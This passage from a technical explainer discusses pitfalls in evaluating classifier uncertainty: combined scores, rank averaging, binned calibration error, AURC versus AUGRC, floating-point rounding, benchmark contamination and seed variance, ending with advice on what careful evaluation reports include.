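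Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for anyone who needs one method for all three tasks, and DDU if computation is limited. The DDU recommendation is riskier because DDU scored far below the single network on near unknown classes and ordered regret almost at random on DCIC, a task that probly's comparison doesn't include.

### What carries over to large pretrained models

The networks in all three studies are small by current standards, and few had the kind of broad pretraining that Plex had:

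- For CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights.
- For DCIC, Paplhám and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights.
- For APPA-REAL, they trained a small network on the frozen features of a larger one that had already learned to estimate age from faces.
- For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet itself.

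The theory applies to networks of any size because the ideal scores follow from the definitions of the tasks, but the rankings of methods may not carry over from one size to another. Rankings can change even between datasets. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, nine of the thirteen tasks had substantially different rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Size may also matter more than method for some tasks, as it did when Plex detected unknown classes.

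Selective prediction and regret could also agree less as models improve. When Paplhám and colleagues increased the number of labelled CIFAR-10 training images from 2,000 to 45,000, average regret fell from 2.19 to 0.34. If large-scale pretraining lowers regret further, more of the remaining risk will be noise, and the close agreement between the two tasks on CIFAR-10H may weaken. Fine-tuning on one label per image could prevent this divergence by keeping models too confident about ambiguous images. The released Plex models and the human labels in ImageNet ReaL-H would allow a direct test.

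## When does a combined score mislead?

A combined score depends partly on how many metrics a suite happens to have for each skill. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on eight robustness metrics and 0.5 on two uncertainty metrics, while model B scores 0.8 on all ten. (These are new models, unrelated to the A and B of the first section.)

| Average taken over | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The ten metrics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
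| The two areas | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If uncertainty has a weight of w, A's score is 0.9 − 0.4w, so A leads when w is below 25%. Averaging over metrics gives uncertainty a weight of 20%, and averaging over areas gives it 50%. Neither weight is based on how much a user needs good uncertainty estimates.

Plex's average score over 139 vision metrics tracks pretraining performance very closely, as do its scores for robust generalisation and adaptation. Its uncertainty score tracks pretraining performance much less closely, so the overall score may mostly reflect the other two areas. Tran and colleagues report a separate score for each area, so readers can weight the areas themselves.

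The spread of each metric matters as well as the number of metrics. If a model halves its ECE from 2% to 1%, one of Plex's metrics rises from 98 to 99, and the overall average rises by only 0.007 points. A single very bad result can have a much larger effect. The dropout ensemble, for example, scored −33 for log-loss on Indian retina scans. If a model scored 87 on the other 138 metrics, one such score would lower its average by about 0.86 points, roughly a third of the range between the four models in the Plex appendix. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on combining benchmark results, also warns that a few outlier tasks can dominate an average.

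### Average ranks have their own problem

Tran and colleagues also rank the models on each metric and compare their average ranks. Ranks remove the differences in scale, but they ignore the size of each gap, and adding another model can reverse the order of two models already in the comparison. Suppose X beats Y on six metrics and Y beats X on four, so X has the better average rank. If a third model, Z, ranks below both on the six metrics and between them on the other four, Y moves ahead, with an average rank of 1.6 to X's 1.8, even though neither model's scores have changed.

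| | X and Y only | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| Order on six metrics | X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Order on four metrics | Y, X | Y, Z, X |
| Average place of X | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average place of Y | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Y now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed. This could easily happen in a comparison like Plex's, where several models are variants of one another and may do well on the same metrics.

No rule for combining rankings avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a rule that follows a single voter can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two options must not depend on a third. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight ways to combine rankings, lets users set their own preferences, and tests whether the order survives when some task scores are missing. *Beyond Arrow* looks for conditions under which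 a combined ranking is meaningful. It combines the metrics within each dataset before combining the datasets, so a dataset with many metrics need not count for more.

### Calibration error depends on the bins

ECE can miss large errors if its bins are too wide. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.82 confidence and gets 92 right, then makes 100 at 0.88 confidence and gets 78 right. The confidence is off by 0.10 in each group. If both groups fall in one bin, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this as opposite errors hidden within a bin.

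Bins with too few predictions can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 gets exactly nine out of ten predictions right only about 39% of the time. With ten predictions per bin, chance alone gives it an average ECE of about 0.07, compared with about 0.008 with 1,000 per bin. A difference of 0.01 between two models that would be real on a large test set can therefore be due to chance on a small one.

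One remedy is to estimate how much of the gap comes from chance and subtract it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends these corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use uncorrected estimates reject well-calibrated models too often.

Another remedy does without bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, build on the fact that calibration error equals the loss that a perfect correction of the model's probabilities would remove:

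$$\text{CE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big] - \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)\big]$$

Here f(X) is the model's prediction, ℓ is a proper scoring rule and g is a correction. For example, a model might always give an event a probability of 0.9 when the event happens 80% of the time. The model's average squared error is 0.17. Changing every forecast to 0.8 lowers the error to 0.16, and the difference of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between the original forecast and the event's frequency. Berta and colleagues extend the method to the absolute gap that ECE is meant to measure.

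The correction is fitted on one part of the data, and its improvement is measured on another. A fitted correction can't beat the best possible one on average, so this estimate tends to be too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. In tests where the true error was known, this method was among the most accurate of 17 methods for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two. However, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the squared calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

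Even with better estimation, a model can also score well on ECE by always predicting the most common label. If 10% of comments are toxic, a model that calls every comment harmless with 90% confidence has an ECE of 0, an accuracy of 90% and a calibration AUROC of 0.5. These three metrics average 80 on Plex's scale, even though the model never identifies a toxic comment.

### Accuracy and ranking in one number

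Calibration AUROC has a different weakness, because it scores each model on how well its uncertainty identifies its own mistakes. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and a calibration AUROC of 0.80. A change in training then makes it wrong on another 5% of inputs, all of which it was already very unsure about. These new mistakes are easy to detect, so the AUROC rises to about 0.87 even though the model is less accurate.

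In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared Monte Carlo dropout with ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct label. ConfidNet had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. On a measure that reflects both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores, dropout did better on both datasets.

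They also objected to testing methods in separate groups. Papers on unknown classes, selective prediction and error detection often share the stated goal of catching a classifier's mistakes, but they use different metrics and rarely compare their methods with one another. Tests of unknown classes don't measure mistakes directly, because a detector loses points for flagging a familiar image that the classifier got wrong.

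When Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods on the same datasets and shifts, none beat ordinary softmax confidence on all of them. Methods designed for unknown classes did best when the new images were very different from the training data. Softmax confidence was usually better on distorted images and new subtypes of known classes.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate on the answered inputs over all rejection rates. It therefore equals 1 minus the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Two years later, a team that included Jaeger argued against AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), showing that it gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes.

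The table compares three imaginary models that each make ten predictions. Position 1 is the most confident prediction. Lower values are better for the last two measures.

| Model | Positions of errors | Accuracy | Calibration AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| F | 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| G | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

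Models E and F are equally accurate and rank their errors equally well, but E's AURC is twice as high. G is less accurate than E and ranks its errors worse, yet it has the better AURC. This happens because E's most confident prediction is wrong, so its error rate is 100% when it answers only that input and 50% when it answers two.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all inputs, including the rejected ones. This *generalised risk* is the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly. The area under its curve, AUGRC, follows from accuracy and calibration AUROC:

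$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The second term is the value for a perfect ranking, and the first is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. Improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers the total. In the earlier example, where extra mistakes raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87, AUGRC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.023 to 0.028.

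Switching measures can change which methods look best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching measures changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to a dropout method than to one that was more accurate and better at ranking its errors. A handful of confident mistakes, out of 446 mistakes in total, caused most of this result. These images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC partly penalised the better method for faults in the dataset.

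AURC's defenders could reply that a confident mistake is especially dangerous because nobody will check it. Traub and colleagues agree that the error rate on answered inputs is useful once a clinic has fixed its referral rate. They object to averaging that error rate over every possible referral rate, including those at which the model answers almost nothing.

They also criticise the F1-retention area used in the Shifts benchmark. With a perfect ranking, a model that is right 56% of the time gets an area of about 0.71, while a model that is always right gets only 0.61. Accuracy in the precipitation task was close to 56%, and near that level the area hardly changes with accuracy. The comparisons on that task are therefore probably fair tests of ranking, but they barely reflect accuracy.

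### Rounding can spoil a ranking

Rounding also affects confidence scores from large, accurate models. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, so 0.99999999 and 0.9999999999 both become exactly 1. The two predictions are then tied, even if one was much less certain than the other.

Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on a pretrained Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Its calibration AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. Smaller convolutional networks lost very little at 32 bits because they were less confident. Rounding might also partly explain why the large Plex model had a lower calibration AUROC on CIFAR-10 than the medium-sized one. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling first fixes the problem.

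### Has the model already seen the test?

Plex's largest pretraining set, JFT, is private, so outsiders can't search it for copies of the test images or check what pretraining on 4 billion images contributed.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that C4, the public text used to pretrain T5-Plex, contains examples from language benchmarks. This doesn't show that Plex's three language tasks are among those benchmarks. It also doesn't show that any overlap helped some uncertainty methods more than others, since all the T5 models in the comparison started from the same pretraining.

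Removing exact copies of test examples from the training data isn't enough to prevent inflated scores. *Beyond the Black Box* also describes experiments in which altered versions of test examples improved results almost as much as clean data of the same kind. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces a contamination score that is close to 100% for datasets included in training. Some datasets outside the training data still scored up to 60%, because the training data contained similar text. The usual checks for shared strings of words can't detect this kind of overlap.

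*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) advises researchers to assume that language models have been trained on any openly available benchmark, and says that nobody yet knows how to measure the effect well. Tests newer than the model, such as those using the medical-device reports in MADE, avoid this problem, but according to the guidelines, researchers probably can't replace benchmarks fast enough.

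Overlap between the pretraining data and the unknown classes can make a detector look better or worse. If pretraining included labelled pictures of coyotes, the network may have learned features that separate coyotes from dogs, which makes coyotes easier to detect later. The test then measures how many classes the pretraining covered, so the result may not hold for a class that is new to the network, even if this coverage is a real benefit to users.

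Overlap in fine-tuning has the opposite effect and lowers the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines tests that reuse one of the training classes as the "unknown" class. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to treat that class as familiar. Leaving the class out of training raised the AUROC to 0.911.

The paper also proposes a check for this mistake. It flags tests where a classifier trained with labels can separate the known and unknown images almost perfectly, but detectors without labels mostly fail. The check caught 18 of 20 contaminated tests and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. It also flagged one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, which the paper describes as hard for other reasons. The standard pairs therefore seem free of this fault, though the check wasn't designed to find overlap with pretraining.

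### Tests that are too easy or wrongly labelled

Some pairs of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, no longer separate good models from bad ones. Including such a test in an average adds nearly the same amount to every model's score, which makes real differences on other tests look smaller. Including it in a ranking exaggerates tiny differences, because a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1 on a hard test. Treating differences within the margin of error as ties would fix the ranking, but telling the models apart would still require harder tests.

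In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these images using an AI description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed one of those classes, and 980 were too ambiguous to use. For example, one fish labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet is a Denison barb.

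These images come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector can't separate them by photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of known images and counted how many unknown ones it also accepted. Every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of the unknown images. For the best detectors on conventional classifiers, this error rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, another recent test whose creators checked every image by hand.

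The mislabelled images, about 1.3% of the validation set, also affect older tests, which count them as known. A perfect detector would treat them like any other unknown image, so its AUROC could reach only about 0.993. This limit hardly matters for ImageNet against Places365, where Plex's best score is 0.842, but it would matter for a pair on which models score above 0.99.

### Tuning and random seeds

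A team that tries many methods on a test and reports the best one will usually overstate how good that method is. If 21 detectors are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the top score will on average exceed the detectors' true level by about 1.9 standard errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors, but this strengthens their conclusion because even the best-scoring detector failed.

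The problem is worse if the model is chosen using shifted data that should be unseen until the final test. Using a few Indian retina scans greatly improved the choice of model for India, which is a sensible approach for an Indian clinic. But the resulting score doesn't show how well the model would do in a country where no scans were available beforehand. Shifts 2.0 handles this by using data from one new hospital for development and from a different one for the final test.

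Chance differences between training runs can also change how methods rank. If a model's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Five runs of each model reduce that error to about 0.3 points. Jaeger and colleagues used five runs for most datasets but needed ten for CAMELYON, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, because its results varied so much.

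More runs don't remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images. To measure that uncertainty, Traub and colleagues drew 500 random resamples of each test set and ranked the methods on every one. Some methods significantly beat the method ranked just above them in a direct comparison, but had a worse average rank because their own ranks varied more. Traub and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a method from its average rank alone.

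Researchers usually repeat only the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, because pretraining costs too much to repeat often. This makes it hard to know how much of a model's published lead comes from one lucky pretraining run.

### What a careful report includes

A careful report first gives each task's result in its own units, with accuracy, ranking and calibration kept separate. If one model leads on every result, it will have the best combined score whatever the weights. Otherwise, the report should state the weights behind any combined score and show how far they can change before a different model wins.

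The report should also show what errors and abstentions cost. Models E and F have the same accuracy, calibration AUROC and AUGRC, but they suit different users. Suppose each abstention costs 1 unit, and the user picks the number of predictions to accept that gives the lowest average cost per input:

| Cost of an error | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 (accept nine) | 0.4 (accept all ten) |
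| 10 | 1.0 (accept none) | 0.6 (accept four) |

E is better when errors do little harm, because its least confident prediction is one of its two mistakes, but its most confident prediction is also wrong, which makes it useless when errors do serious harm. A full curve of errors against abstentions lets each user weigh the two for their own case, which they can't do from the area under the curve alone.

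These results should be reported with the compute each method uses. Torch-Uncertainty reports both the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations, and both are necessary because some methods, such as singular-value ensembles, save memory but not computation. The amount of tuning should be reported too, since a method that needs 50 trial runs may be impractical for a small team.

Finally, the report should state the number of training runs, how much results varied between them, and which data were used for tuning. Lafage and colleagues also publish their code, trained models and corrupted test images, so another team can recompute the scores with different bins, weights or costs without retraining the models.
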